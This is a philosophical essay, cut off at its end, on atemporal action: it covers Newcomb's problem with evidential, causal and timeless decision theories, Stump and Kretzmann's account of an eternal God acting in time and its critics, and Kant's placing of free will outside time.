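# Atemporal action and timeless decision theories

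## Newcomb's problem and the meanings of "timeless"

Atemporal action is action that has no position in time and no duration, even if its effects are in time. Every familiar action has both, as when someone signs a letter on Tuesday and takes four seconds to do it. Theologians who hold that God made the world and is not in time need atemporal action to be possible. So did Immanuel Kant, who placed the free will outside time but still credited it with beginning things. *Timeless Freedom in Kant* states the basic puzzle about that claim, which is how something can begin outside of time.

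Some decision theorists, who study what it is rational to choose, also apply the word "timeless" to the everyday choices of ordinary agents. In *Timeless Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky (2010) gives that name to a rule of choice and opens with Newcomb's problem, a puzzle about two boxes. "Timeless" has at least four meanings across the theological and decision-theoretic literatures, so we can't safely assume that theologians and decision theorists are writing about the same subject.

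### Four meanings

On the traditional view, God exists outside time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Eternity in Christian Thought* traces this view to Augustine and to Boethius, a philosopher who died around 525. Boethius defined eternity as "the complete, simultaneous and perfect possession of everlasting life". An eternal being in this sense is alive, but no part of its life comes before any other. Thomas Aquinas thought it made no sense to ask how many years God has existed.

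The tenseless view, or block universe, holds that past, present and future events are equally real and that no moment is objectively "now". On this view, the great fire of Rome is as real as today's events, but it still has a date and a duration and still comes before them, so the view doesn't place events outside time. Part of the confusion comes from terminology, since philosophers call the claim that all times are equally real "eternalism", and some have used the same word for the timelessness of God.

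Abstract things may also be outside time simply because they are abstract, but being abstract does not make them agents. The product of 7 and 8 is 56, and it seems as misplaced to ask when that became true as to ask where. A calculator displays 56 at a particular moment, but the value of the function has no date. It also has no life, which Eleonore Stump and Norman Kretzmann, two modern defenders of Boethius, list as the first ingredient of eternity. Their requirement excludes numbers and sets.

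Finally, someone can choose without regard to when information arrives. A bidder decides on Monday to bid up to $200 for a painting, and keeps to that limit on Tuesday whatever she learns in the saleroom. Her limit is a simple example of a policy, a rule that assigns an act to every observation the agent might make. Under updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai proposed, an agent always chooses the policy that is best as judged before any observation, and keeps to it afterwards. The bidder still thinks and acts in time, but she does not revise her limit in light of what she learns on Tuesday.

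An argument about one of these meanings of "timeless" may not apply to another. For example, one argument holds that a being outside time decides nothing, because deciding involves a change in one's state of mind and that change needs time. This is a serious objection to an eternal God who acts. Defenders of such a God answer that there may be a kind of deciding without change, and Lodzinski (1998), in *The Eternal Act*, claims that one can construct a model of how God timelessly decides to create the world. Either way, the objection does not apply to the bidder, whose state of mind changed in the usual way on Monday evening. Conversely, the fact that 7 × 8 has its value at no particular time does not show that a mind could make a decision at no particular time.

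The tenseless view likewise doesn't imply that God is eternal, since all times could be equally real without any being existing outside them. It may still help someone defend God's eternity against a well-known argument. According to that argument, God knows everything and so knows what time it is now. Because that changes from minute to minute, God changes and is therefore in time. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on eternity explains, this argument needs fundamental facts about what is happening now, and on the tenseless view there are none. The entry then gives a revised version of the argument, in which even if *what* a knower believes need not change, *how* she believes it may have to.

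Even decision theorists use "timeless" in more than one way. LessWrong's *Timeless Decision Theory*, a wiki article from the forum where much of this work appeared, summarizes Yudkowsky's rule as deciding as if you were determining the output of the abstract computation you carry out. An agent following this rule still updates on its observations before comparing its options, a step that UDT drops. Yudkowsky's theory is therefore timeless in that it appeals to an abstract computation, but its recommendations can depend on when information arrives.

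### The two boxes

William Newcomb, a theoretical physicist at the Livermore laboratory in California, devised the problem, and the philosopher Robert Nozick first published it in 1969. A predictor examines a person and forecasts whether she will take only an opaque box ("one-boxing") or both the opaque box and a clear one ("two-boxing"). The predictor then puts $1,000 in the clear box. It puts $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it forecast one-boxing, and nothing if it forecast two-boxing. After this, nobody can alter the contents. The person then makes her choice and keeps the money in whatever she takes. She knows all of these arrangements but not the forecast, and she has good reason to think the predictor reliable.

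| | Forecast: one box | Forecast: two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| She takes the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| She takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Details vary from telling to telling. In *Reflections on Newcomb's problem* (Gardner, 1974), a *Scientific American* column that Gardner turned over to him, Nozick restated the puzzle. His predictor is a "Being", perhaps a graduate student from another planet who is testing a theory of human psychology, or perhaps God. He gives no figure for the Being's accuracy, saying only that the chooser has "enormous confidence" in it. He also closes a loophole by having the Being leave the second box empty if it predicts that she will let a random event decide for her. The first box is now usually described as clear, for instance in *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory* (Schmidtz and Wright, 2008), but Nozick's 1974 text says only that it contains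 $1,000.

Nozick reported in 1969 that nearly everyone finds the answer obvious but that people split almost evenly over which answer is right. In the first 148 letters from Gardner's readers who tried to resolve the puzzle, 89 writers would take only the second box and 37 would take both. Another 13 thought the conditions impossible or inconsistent, five recommended some form of cheating, and four held that no such predictor could exist. The Wikipedia article *Newcomb's problem* cites a 2020 survey of professional philosophers in which 39.0 percent chose both boxes and 31.2 percent chose one.

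### Two rules of choice

Both sides accept that a rational agent picks the act with the highest expected utility. Utility measures how much the agent values an outcome, and in this problem dollars can stand in for it. An act's expected utility is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. The two sides disagree about which probabilities to use.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* uses a small example to show where the dispute comes from. A student reasons that studying is wasted effort whether he is going to pass his exam or fail it, so he had better not study. He forgets that studying makes passing more likely. To evaluate studying, he has to weight "pass" by the probability of passing *if he studies*, and that "if" can be read in two ways.

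Evidential decision theory (EDT) reads it as an ordinary conditional probability, meaning how likely a state of the world is given the information that the agent performs the act. Write A for an act, Sᵢ for the possible states of the world and u for utility. The value of the act is then

V(A) = Σᵢ P(Sᵢ | A) × u(A & Sᵢ)

and the rule is to choose the act that, taken as evidence, gives the highest expected value. Yudkowsky puts it informally as choosing the act that you would be glad to hear you had chosen. The formula does not mention causes anywhere. Lewis, in *Causal decision theory* (1981), makes this point about the theory in its best-known form, that of Richard Jeffrey, and he also grants that it is simple, elegant and powerful.

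Causal decision theory (CDT) starts from the thought that evidence and influence can part company. Toss a coin of unknown bias and get heads: that is some evidence that the next toss will land heads too, but it does nothing to bring the next head about. The rule in CDT is to choose the act whose causal consequences have the highest expected value. Robert Stalnaker suggested in 1972 that the way to do this was to replace the conditional probability with the probability of a conditional:

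U(A) = Σᵢ P(A > Sᵢ) × u(A & Sᵢ)

Here "A > Sᵢ" stands for the sentence "if the agent were to do A, Sᵢ would obtain". Lewis's version avoids such sentences. It divides the possibilities into dependency hypotheses, written Kᵢ, each of which is a complete account of how the things the agent cares about do and do not depend causally on what she does now:

U(A) = Σᵢ P(Kᵢ) × u(Kᵢ & A)

The weight P(Kᵢ) is not conditional on A, so the agent judges how likely each causal set-up is without treating her own act as a clue to which one she is in. The two versions differ in some hard cases but give the same answer in Newcomb's problem.

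### The arithmetic

Let R be the predictor's accuracy, the same for people who take one box and for people who take two. For a follower of EDT, taking one box makes it likely, with probability R, that the million is there:

V(one box) = R × 1,000,000 + (1 − R) × 0 = 1,000,000R

If she takes both, she finds the million only when the predictor has got her wrong:

V(two boxes) = (1 − R) × 1,001,000 + R × 1,000 = 1,000 + 1,000,000(1 − R)

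The first exceeds the second when 2,000,000R is greater than 1,001,000, that is, when R exceeds 0.5005.

| Accuracy R | V(one box) | V(two boxes) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | $500,000 | $501,000 |
| 0.5005 | $500,500 | $500,500 |
| 0.6 | $600,000 | $401,000 |
| 0.9 | $900,000 | $101,000 |
| 0.99 | $990,000 | $11,000 |

So EDT favours taking one box even when the predictor is barely more accurate than a coin toss. The threshold is this low because the hidden prize is a thousand times the visible one. In general, the threshold is ½ plus half the ratio of the visible prize to the hidden one, so it would be 0.55 if the hidden prize were only $10,000.

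For CDT the accuracy drops out. Let p be the chooser's probability that the forecast was "one box". Since her act does not cause the forecast, p is the same number whichever act she is considering:

U(one box) = 1,000,000p

U(two boxes) = 1,001,000p + 1,000(1 − p) = 1,000,000p + 1,000

Two-boxing comes out $1,000 ahead for every value of p. She doesn't need to know p, because in each column of the first table the payoff in the lower row is larger than the payoff in the upper row. Decision theorists therefore say that two-boxing *dominates* one-boxing.

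Whether one act dominates the other depends on how one divides up the states of the world. Nozick's 1974 comments include a second table with the same payoffs, but its columns are "he predicts correctly" and "he predicts incorrectly". In this table, taking both boxes yields $1,000 or $1,001,000, and taking one yields $1,000,000 or $0, so neither act is better in both columns. A causal theorist has a reason to prefer the original columns, because her choice has no causal effect on what is in the box but does affect whether the prediction is correct. If the box already holds a million dollars, she makes the prediction correct by taking one box and incorrect by taking two.

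Writers disagree about how accurate the predictor must be. Nozick thought it crucial that the predictor be almost certain to be right, and he presumed that at an accuracy of 0.6 everybody would take both boxes. The statistician Radford Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, thinks many people would still take one box at 0.6, and he notes that several recent writers on the problem assume 90 percent. By the table above, anyone who takes EDT's formula at face value should also take one box at 0.6.

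Neal points out, however, that the EDT calculation must use the chooser's own probabilities, given everything she knows, and a success rate measured over other people may not apply to her. He takes a story by Viger, Hefer and Viger in which an oracle with a 99 percent record asks a contestant only whether she is a graduate student in philosophy. She is, and her classmates' scorn for one-boxers has shown her that philosophy students are two-boxers. She can therefore work out, before choosing, that the box is empty. Her choice is no longer evidence about the contents, so followers of both EDT and CDT would take both boxes. The case is a real Newcomb problem only if nothing else she knows changes the probability that the forecast is right, given the act she chooses.

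### Why the order of events matters

The disagreement would disappear if the predictor watched her choose before filling the opaque box or leaving it empty. Taking one box would then cause the million to be there, so both formulas would give $1,000,000 for one-boxing and $1,000 for two-boxing.

The two rules also agree if she can act early enough. Yudkowsky imagines a chooser who can make an unbreakable resolution before the predictor examines her. Resolving to take one box would then help cause the million to be there, so a follower of CDT would do it, even if she came to regret it once the box was full. Some of Gardner's correspondents had also recognized that timing matters. They would try hard to settle on one box if the prediction came after they had started thinking about the problem, and would take both if it came before. A few hoped to settle on one box and then switch at the last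 minute, but Nozick observed that this underestimates the predictor.

The rules conflict, then, only when she deliberates after she can no longer affect what is in the box. Neal therefore builds a long pause into his statement of the problem. The predictor fills the boxes first, and the chooser then gets as much time as she wants, with pencil and paper. He dismisses a proposal to base the prediction on brain signals that precede conscious awareness of a decision by 350 to 400 milliseconds, because that leaves less than half a second between prediction and choice.

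Nick Bostrom's "Meta-Newcomb" problem, which Yudkowsky retells, makes the dependence on timing awkward for CDT. The predictor may already have filled the box or may be waiting to see the choice, and the chooser cannot tell which. A second predictor with a perfect record tells her that either she will take both boxes and the first predictor will act afterwards, or she will take only the opaque box and the first predictor has already acted. A follower of EDT takes only the opaque box and expects a million. A follower of CDT who supposes that she will take both boxes must conclude that the first predictor has yet to act, so she should take only the opaque box. If she supposes that she will take only the opaque box, she must conclude that its contents are already fixed, so she should take both.

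"Before" and "after" have their everyday meaning in all of these cases, even on the tenseless view of time. If the predictor fills the box at eleven and she chooses at noon, the two events may be equally real, but eleven still comes before noon, and their being equally real does not make the choice a cause of the filling. If backward causation were possible and her choice at noon could bring about what the predictor did at eleven, the probability of "if she were to take one box, the million would be there" would rise to match the predictor's accuracy, and CDT would also favour taking one box. Nozick set that possibility aside in 1969.

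## Whether an eternal God could act

The fullest defence of atemporal action concerns God and starts from Boethius's definition of eternity. He thought that in God's life nothing has gone and nothing is still to come. Someone who lives in time, by contrast, has already lost yesterday, does not yet have tomorrow, and has only the passing moment of today. Living for ever wouldn't change this, because most of an endless life in time would always be over or still to come. Boethius called that sort of endlessness "sempiternity" to distinguish it from God's eternity.

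In *Eternity*, Stump and Kretzmann (1981) find four ingredients in Boethius's definition of eternity: life, the absence of any beginning or end, duration, and possession all at once. The last two are hard to combine. Stump and Kretzmann credit God with "atemporal duration", which lasts but has no earlier and later parts. Comparing eternity to a point, which has no ends because it has no length, would avoid the difficulty, but they reject this reading, partly because Boethius describes the eternal as "remaining" and enduring. They trace the idea of atemporal duration to Greek philosophers who thought that nothing in time really lasts, because the past no longer exists, the future does not exist yet, and the present is an instant with no length.

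Paul Fitzgerald objected that anything extended must have distinguishable parts. In *Eternity, Awareness, and Action*, Stump and Kretzmann (1992) reply with the example of a mother who hears her son yell for help as he flies off his skateboard. The sound takes time, but no part of that time contains a part of her hearing him yell for help, so her experience seems extended yet indivisible. In *The Eternal Present and Stump-Kretzmann Eternity*, Craig (1999) answers that they confuse her experience with the interval it occupies, which anyone can divide in thought. He concludes that an "extension" in which nobody could tell two points apart is no different from a point.

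Craig seems right about that, but it matters less for divine action than it might seem. He grants that a pointlike eternity could still be permanent. Stump and Kretzmann's case for divine action relies on the claim that God's whole life is present to every time, which doesn't obviously require that life to have length.

### Simultaneity between time and eternity

To affect anything in time, God must stand in some relation to it. That relation can't be "earlier than" or "later than", since either would place God's life in the series of dates. Stump and Kretzmann conclude that it must be a kind of simultaneity, which they define in steps.

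In general, two things are simultaneous if they exist or occur together. For two temporal events this means "at the same time", and for two eternal ones it means "at the same eternal present". No such phrase works for one temporal thing and one eternal thing. "At the same time" would put God in time, "at the same eternal present" would make temporal things eternal, and Stump and Kretzmann recognize no third way of existing that the two could share.

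To get round this they borrow an idea from the special theory of relativity. Lightning strikes both ends of a train moving at six-tenths of the speed of light. For an observer on the embankment the two flashes are simultaneous, but for an observer on the train the front flash comes first. Neither observer is wrong, because events are simultaneous only relative to a frame of reference. Stump and Kretzmann therefore define their relation from two standpoints. Two things are "ET-simultaneous" (for "eternal-temporal") if and only if:

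1. one of them is eternal and the other is temporal;
2. for some observer in eternity, both are present, the eternal one as eternally present and the temporal one because the observer sees it as temporally present;
3. for some observer in time, both are present, the temporal one as temporally present and the eternal one because the observer sees it as eternally present.

An "observer" here can be anything that fixes a frame of reference, even a device for recording flashes.

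Their 1992 article represents eternity and time as two parallel lines, with eternity as the upper one. Light stands for being present. From a standpoint in time, a dot of light moves steadily along the lower line while the whole upper line is lit. From the standpoint of eternity, both lines are lit from end to end.

Anthony Kenny had argued that this sort of view is absurd, because if his typing and the great fire of Rome are both simultaneous with the whole of eternity, then Nero is fiddling while Kenny types. That doesn't follow on the new definition. Kenny's typing and the fire are both temporal, so they fail the first condition and cannot be ET-simultaneous with each other, even if each is ET-simultaneous with eternity.

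Two later critics objected to the word "observed". William Hasker argued that a God who merely observes temporal beings as present is not directly aware of them, and Delmas Lewis argued that only an eternal thing could really be present to an eternal being. Stump and Kretzmann replied that theists already believe God is present to every place without being in space, so they should not assume that being present to every time requires being in time. They also replaced observation in their definition with the requirement that a being in either frame can enter into "direct and immediate causal relations" with both things and, if it is capable of awareness, can be directly aware of both.

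The revision makes the account circular, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on eternity explains. ET-simultaneity was introduced because an eternal being and a temporal one could interact only if they were in some sense simultaneous. If the definition of simultaneity already includes the ability to interact, it can't explain how interaction is possible. Anyone who doubts that God can act on the world will doubt that any pair of things satisfies the new definition.

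In *Time and Eternity* (1991), Brian Leftow seeks a less peculiar relation. He lets "now" apply in the same sense to God and to things in time, so that something can occur now without being earlier or later than other events. He also argues that no distance separates God from anything in space, since God is not in space. He treats this as a distance of zero that never varies, and infers that nothing moves relative to God. Because he thinks all change depends on motion, he concludes that nothing changes relative to God either. On his view, God's acts and their effects all occur together in eternity's frame of reference, while in a temporal frame the effects have dates and the acts occur only "at eternity".

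This allows an undated act to have a dated effect, but the steps are doubtful. Having no distance from something is not obviously the same as being at zero distance from it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the same reasoning implies that every object in space touches the number 3, a consequence Leftow accepts.

Page (2024), in *Timelessness à la Leftow*, thinks critics have missed the theory's central analogy, which is with separate timelines. Suppose there are two series of events, each with its own past, present and future, and no event in one is earlier than, later than or simultaneous with any event in the other. People in the first series can truly say that an event in the second exists, but never that it exists *now*. On this theory, God's eternity stands to our time as the second series stands to the first, except that God's life is not internally temporal. Page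 argues that this is compatible with presentism, roughly the view that only present things exist, because each series can have its own present.

The analogy gives a clear sense in which something could have a present but no date in our time. It does not yet show that such a thing could affect anything in our time. Stump and Kretzmann had already discussed a similar story about two disconnected universes, which Herbert Nelson had used as an objection to their view. They put Aeneas in one universe, praying for calm seas, and Venus in the other. Even if Venus could somehow learn of the prayer and calm the sea, they say, she could not hear Aeneas or be with him. The God they describe has to be more closely connected to the world than Venus is to Aeneas's universe.

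### The mountain in Illinois

Nelson Pike gave the best-known argument against timeless production in *God and Timelessness* (1970). Suppose a mountain 17,000 feet high came into existence yesterday on the flatlands of Illinois, and a theist says that God produced it. If God produced it yesterday, then both God and his act are located in time. Pike thought it absurd to say instead that God produced it timelessly. The same argument would apply to anything else God made that began to exist at a time, including the world as most theists conceive of it.

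Stump and Kretzmann reply that "yesterday" can modify either God's act or the mountain's coming into existence. An eternal God could not have acted *yesterday* to bring a mountain into existence, but God might still timelessly bring it about that a mountain *came into existence yesterday*. "Timelessly" is ambiguous in the same way. It would be absurd for a mountain to come into existence timelessly, but the theist claims only that God's act of producing it is timeless.

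A human act and its effect both have dates, so we rarely need to distinguish the two. But the dates can differ. If a gardener sets a timer on Monday and it waters the lawn on Thursday, the act doesn't have the same date as its effect. Pike's defenders can reply that the gardener's act still has some date, and that this is what matters. Stump and Kretzmann have shown that Pike did not derive a contradiction. To show further that a timeless act could have an effect in time, they rely on ET-simultaneity. They say that any act of an eternal being is ET-simultaneous with its effect, and that demanding ordinary simultaneity would beg the question.

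They treat answers to prayer in the same way. An answer seems to have to come after the prayer, but they think it only has to occur *because of* the prayer. A mother who makes a snack at 3:00, believing that her son will ask for one when he gets home at 3:30, makes it because of his request. In the Bible, Hannah prays for a child and conceives some days later. If God timelessly wills that she conceive on that day, and wills it because she prayed, God has answered her, although the willing does not come later than the prayer. (The snack is a weaker example than it looks. What moves the mother at 3:00 is her belief that he will ask, and she would have made the snack even if he had then come home and asked for nothing.)

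Craig restates Pike's objection so that it no longer depends on where the word "yesterday" goes. If God acts in the temporal world, God is really related to it as cause to effect. When the world begins, God gains a new relation to it, that of sustaining it or at least existing alongside it, and gains another such relation at each later moment. God need not change inwardly to gain these relations, just as a woman need not change inwardly to become an aunt when her sister has a baby. But she becomes an aunt on a particular day, and Craig thinks that God likewise enters time when the world begins.

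Aquinas avoided such a conclusion by holding that the world is really related to God but God is not really related to the world. Craig finds this doctrine exceptionally difficult, and it is hard to see how it could be true of a God who causes things. Hasker compared time to space, where God acts at every place without being in any. Craig replies that space has no tense. God need not be here to create something here, but it is much less clear how God could sustain something now without existing now.

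That answer also shows how much Craig's argument depends on time having an objective "now". On the tenseless view, no fact about which moment God is sustaining ever changes. God's relations to the mountain's first day and to its second day both simply hold. A defender of timeless action can therefore escape the argument by giving up the objective present. But Stump and Kretzmann want an eternal God who can act in a world where time really passes, and Craig's objection to that combination is strong.

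Craig holds that God is timeless without the world and in time once there is a world. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also points out a difficulty with this view. God's life seems to have two phases, with the timeless one first, but nothing timeless can come first. Craig replies that the timeless phase is "before" creation only in a manner of speaking, but this seems to restate his view more than defend it.

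### Whether a timeless mind could be a person

Other critics doubt that anything timeless could be an agent. Robert Coburn argued in 1963 that a person must be able to do at least some of the following: remember, anticipate, reflect, deliberate, decide, intend and act intentionally. He thought all of these require time, and concluded that no eternal being could be a person. J. R. Lucas made the broader claim that all consciousness involves time. On his view, time would exist if a conscious God existed, even if God had created nothing.

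Craig (1998), in *Divine Timelessness and Personhood*, defends the coherence of a timeless person against both of them. He imagines God existing alone, which sets aside the question of whether a timeless person could act on the world. God believes that 7 + 5 = 12, that no human beings exist, and every other unchanging truth, and never gains or loses a belief. On a relational theory of time, time cannot exist without events, so there would be no time in this situation and God's consciousness would be timeless.

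Lucas had conceded that he could not argue for his claim "except by citing poetry". Richard Gale did argue for it, on the grounds that consciousness is a process stretched out in time and that it makes sense to ask how long someone has known logic. Craig replies that the question shows only that knowing *can* go on for a period. Stump and Kretzmann make the related grammatical point that you can answer "What have you been doing for the past two hours?" with "studying logic" but not with "knowing logic".

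Nobody has shown that a timeless consciousness is incoherent, but Craig's positive case for one depends on the relational theory of time. Lucas believed that time could pass while nothing happened, and that a changeless mind could be aware of its passing. Anyone who agrees with Lucas will think Craig has described a God who exists in time while nothing happens.

Craig answers Coburn's list partly by distinguishing having a capacity from using it. People in dreamless sleep are still persons even though they do not deliberate or intend anything. Similarly, God might be timeless without having to be, and so might have the capacity to remember but nothing to remember. This reply protects God's status as a person but does little to show that God could act timelessly, since it implies that a God who began to remember or anticipate would be in time. Craig's more useful replies address particular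 items on the list, and some are much easier to defend than others.

### Deliberating, deciding, intending and carrying out

A woman selling her house spends a week weighing two offers, settles on one, intends for a month to sign the contract, and then signs it. In her case, deliberating, deciding, intending and acting happen one after another, but they might not all have to.

Deliberating does seem to need succession, and Stump and Kretzmann agree that an atemporal God can't do it. But there is an argument that no omniscient God could deliberate, because to deliberate is to work out an answer one doesn't yet have. An omniscient agent already knows every consideration and the conclusion they lead to. If it is also perfectly rational, it will follow them without hesitation, so it never has to make up its mind. This is just as true of an omniscient God in time, so Craig argues that a lack of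 deliberation can't be a special objection to a timeless one.

He adds that it would be bizarre to conclude that omniscient beings are not persons. A critic with no prior belief in an omniscient person might accept that conclusion. But ordinary people often act for reasons without deliberating. For example, someone who sees a toddler heading for the road grabs her because she is in danger, without first weighing up whether to do it.

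Agency, then, seems to require that the agent's reasons explain the choice, and explanation does not have to follow the order of time. The axioms of geometry explain its theorems without coming before them in time. As Craig mentions in a note, Luis de Molina, a sixteenth-century Jesuit, described God's deliberation along these lines. In his account, God considers what every possible creature would freely do in every situation, and this is "logically prior" to the decision to create a world. God's knowledge explains the decision, but there was no time at which God had that knowledge without having made the decision.

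Deciding is harder, because it ordinarily involves a change that a timeless God could not undergo, and Coburn pointed out that one can always ask when a decision happened. In Lodzinski's model, "decision" must therefore mean only that God's will favours one option for a reason and could have favoured another. Craig gives the example of a God who exists alone and refrains from creating a universe. A stone doesn't create a universe either, but it isn't refraining, whereas God chooses between two alternatives by an act of will. Craig counts this act as free because God creates a universe in some other possible worlds and nothing outside God determines what God wills.

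God's willing still differs from the woman's choice between the two offers. Her choice was open until she did something that settled it, but God's willing was never open in that way. We can say only that it might have been different, which is also true of many facts that nobody chose. This is the main difficulty in calling God's willing an act, apart from any question about its effects in the world. Perhaps it is enough that God's will responds to reasons.

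Intending is less of a problem for an eternal God. Gale claimed that nobody can intend or desire what she already has, so intentions must be about the future. Craig's counterexamples are a man dangling from a cliff who wills to hold on, and a sunbather who desires the relaxation she is already enjoying. God could likewise will God's own goodness, or will that a mountain exist on a certain date, without waiting for anything.

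In the woman's case, carrying out the intention takes a few seconds of moving a pen. An omnipotent will needs no pen or intermediate steps. God carries out an intention just by willing the effect, which depends on that willing, so nothing in God has to come before anything else. But a timeless state still has to cause a dated event, and Craig disagrees with Stump and Kretzmann on this point. The psychological objections allow for a recognizable, if thin, kind of agency, but the objection about causing things in a changing world is more serious.

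### The eternal knower as predictor

Boethius wanted a timeless God mainly to reconcile God's knowledge with human freedom. According to a familiar argument, if God believed long ago that someone would lie today, and nobody can now change what God believed, she cannot avoid lying. But if God is timeless, God did not believe it long ago or at any other time. God sees the lie as it happens, and seeing someone lie does not force her to lie.

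David Widerker objected that prophecy puts some of this timeless knowledge into the past. Stump and Kretzmann, in *Prophecy, Past Truth, and Eternity*, discuss a case in which God reveals to a prophet in 1990 that Corazon Aquino will introduce land reform in the Philippines in 1995. The prophet then has foreknowledge from 1990 on, so the familiar argument that foreknowledge rules out freedom applies. Widerker thought this left three bad options: denying that God reveals such things, admitting that prophesied acts are unfree, or saying that people can sometimes bring it about that a past event did not occur. Stump and Kretzmann regard the last as intolerable.

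Stump and Kretzmann answer that few prophecies are specific enough to threaten anyone's freedom. The oracle says that Oedipus will kill his father but not when or where, so he could have walked away from the particular fight in which he did it. A prophecy in the Book of Acts is more specific: Saul has a vision of a man named Ananias coming in and restoring his sight. Ananias is reluctant at first but goes willingly once God explains the purpose. Stump and Kretzmann say that he acts freely even if he could not have avoided the act, because he does what he wants to do and nothing external determines his will. They concede that an agent would not be free if a prophecy specified her act of will in every relevant detail and she found some alternative thinkable, but they are inclined to think that the Bible contains no such prophecy.

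The eighteenth-century theologian Jonathan Edwards argued that no actual prophecy is needed. God *could* write down today what people will do in a hundred years, so what they will do is already inevitable. Stump and Kretzmann answer him as they would answer Kenny. God's knowledge is ET-simultaneous with both today and the future act, but it does not follow that the act is in any sense present or settled today. Alvin Plantinga appeals to past truth instead of prophecy. If Paul will mow his lawn in 1995, then it was already true eighty years ago that God eternally knows that Paul mows it in 1995, and what is past is now necessary. Stump and Kretzmann reply using Plantinga's own test, by which a claim that entails something about 1995 is not strictly about the past and so is not fixed in the way the past is.

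Suppose an eternal God is the predictor in Newcomb's problem. God's knowledge of the choice has no date, but the money goes into the opaque box at eleven and the choice comes at noon. The million dollars is in effect a prophecy, and about as specific as a prophecy could be, since the arrangement fixes who will choose, when, and between which options. Unlike Plantinga's proposition about Paul, the presence of the money in the box at eleven is a plain fact about the past.

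Stump and Kretzmann's account seems to have conflicting implications here. By their concession about detailed prophecies, a chooser who finds both options thinkable is not free. But their remarks on prayer suggest that her choice could affect what is in the box. In a note to their 1981 article, they consider someone who doesn't know how the battle of Waterloo ended and prays for Napoleon to have lost. The prayer and the battle are both present to God, and they hold that such a prayer is not pointless. By the same reasoning, God could put in the million at eleven *because* she takes one box at noon. Her choice would then help to cause the money to be there, by way of eternity, and under CDT she should take one box. Yet if she could also have taken both boxes, she could have done something that would have kept the million out of the box an hour earlier. That is very close to the power over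 the past that they call intolerable.

Craig discussed God as the predictor in *Divine Foreknowledge and Newcomb's Paradox* (1987), without relying on God's eternity. He argued that she should take only the opaque box, because if she took both, God would have foreseen it and left the opaque box empty. He denied that this involves backward causation or changing the past, and concluded that God's foreknowledge leaves her free. On his account, what God believed at eleven depends on what she does at noon, although her act does not cause the belief. Decision theorists call this kind of dependence acausal.

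## Kant's timeless freedom

Kant placed every human being's free will outside time, as defenders of an eternal God do with God, and he made the comparison himself in *Religion within the Boundaries of Mere Reason*. Pereboom (2025) explains in *Kant on Free Will* that Kant thought God acts freely even though God can do only what is best. In Kant's view, only an earlier event that settles what an agent will do threatens freedom, and nothing in God is earlier or later than anything else.

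Human beings are harder to fit into this account because they are born, take time to decide, and sometimes reform. Kant therefore needed to explain how the same person could live in time and have a will outside it.

### Why Kant put freedom outside time

Kant's *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781) argues both against and for transcendental freedom. The argument against it is that a free cause would act under no law of nature, and if it did act under a law, it would just be part of nature. The argument for it is that someone who looks only for natural causes can always ask for an earlier one, while a free cause would end the search. Kant concluded that there could be truth on both sides.

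Kant accepted that earlier events determine every event in time, and he argued that experience requires this. Someone looking over a house may see the roof before the door, though both were there all along, whereas someone watching a ship drift downstream sees it upstream first because it was there first. He thought we could tell a real sequence of events from a mere sequence of perceptions only by supposing that something earlier made the later state follow, according to a law. He applied this to all human conduct. If we knew enough about a person's character and circumstances, he wrote, we could predict everything she did with certainty.

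David Hume and others held that someone can act freely even though earlier events determine her action, as long as the causes are her own desires. Kant called this a "wretched subterfuge". He compared it to the freedom of a turnspit, a clockwork device for rotating roasting meat, which also moves by itself once somebody has wound it up. He did not think uncaused actions would be free either, since he regarded them as blind chance.

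Kant, in the *Critique of Practical Reason* (1788), says that past conditions are no longer in our power when we act, and that without transcendental freedom there could be no moral law and no moral blame. Together with his account of time, this gives the following argument:

1. Earlier events determine every event in time.
2. When someone acts, those earlier events are no longer in her power.
3. So if she existed only in time, she would never act freely.
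4. Morality requires that she be able to act freely.
5. Time belongs to the way things appear to human beings and not to things as they are in themselves.
6. So the same person can be unfree as she appears in time and free as she is in herself.

The fifth step is part of transcendental idealism, Kant's doctrine that space and time are forms the human mind gives to whatever it perceives. Kant illustrates the conclusion with a man who tells a malicious lie. An investigator can trace the lie to a bad upbringing, bad company and a temperament insensitive to shame, and may believe that these causes determined it. We still blame the man, as though he had started a series of consequences entirely by himself. Kant attributes the lie both to the man's "empirical character", which belongs to the chain of natural causes, and to his "intelligible character", which is not in time.

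In *Religion*, Kant similarly distinguishes between the temporal and the rational origin of an act. The temporal origin is the earlier event the act follows from, such as something in the liar's upbringing. The rational origin is its source in reason, such as the liar's principle that he may deceive people when it suits him. Kant thought it was a contradiction to look for the temporal origin of a free act considered as free. The rational origin explains the act without coming before it, much as God's reasons are supposed to explain God's choices.

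Kant claimed only that the idea of timeless freedom contains no contradiction and doesn't conflict with what we know about nature. He didn't think anyone could know from evidence that people are free, or even that such freedom is really possible. He thought the grounds for believing in it had to come from morality.

### Whether anything can begin where nothing happens

Even the claim of consistency is open to doubt. Kant defines transcendental freedom as a power of "absolutely beginning a state", but he also writes that in the self as it is in itself "nothing happens". Joe Saunders makes this apparent conflict the first of his two main objections in *Timeless Freedom in Kant*.

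Kant answers that the free self begins its effects in the world of experience, although its own action does not begin. The lie starts on a particular afternoon but comes from a choice that has no beginning. Stump and Kretzmann said much the same about the mountain in Illinois, and both accounts leave open how something undated can produce something with a date. Saunders thinks that Kant has only moved the puzzle, and that an appeal to rational origins moves it again. But Kant's answer does remove the apparent contradiction between his two statements. Nobody has explained the relation between the action and its effects, but this gap damages Kant's position less than a contradiction would, because he claimed only consistency.

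In 2017, Ralph Walker suggested that words such as "first" and "until" really refer to positions in an order that underlies time but isn't itself time. Saunders replies that if Walker means only that there might be such an order, we still don't know how it relates to the order of events in time. If Walker means that things in themselves really have a time-like order, Saunders argues, he seems to have given up the view he set out to defend.

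Some orders don't involve time. The number 1 comes first among the positive whole numbers and has no date, but it doesn't *do* anything to start the series. Walker's order would allow the free self to come first, but he would still have to say what makes its coming first an action.

### Jane's life

Saunders's other main objection is about everyday moral practice, and he illustrates it with an imaginary woman, Jane, who is born in 1950. In 1968 she spends weeks deciding whether to work for her father's company, which supports the war in Vietnam, then goes to college instead. In 1980 a car hits her and she is in a coma for six months. In 2010 doctors diagnose a degenerative condition, but daily medication preserves her cognitive abilities.

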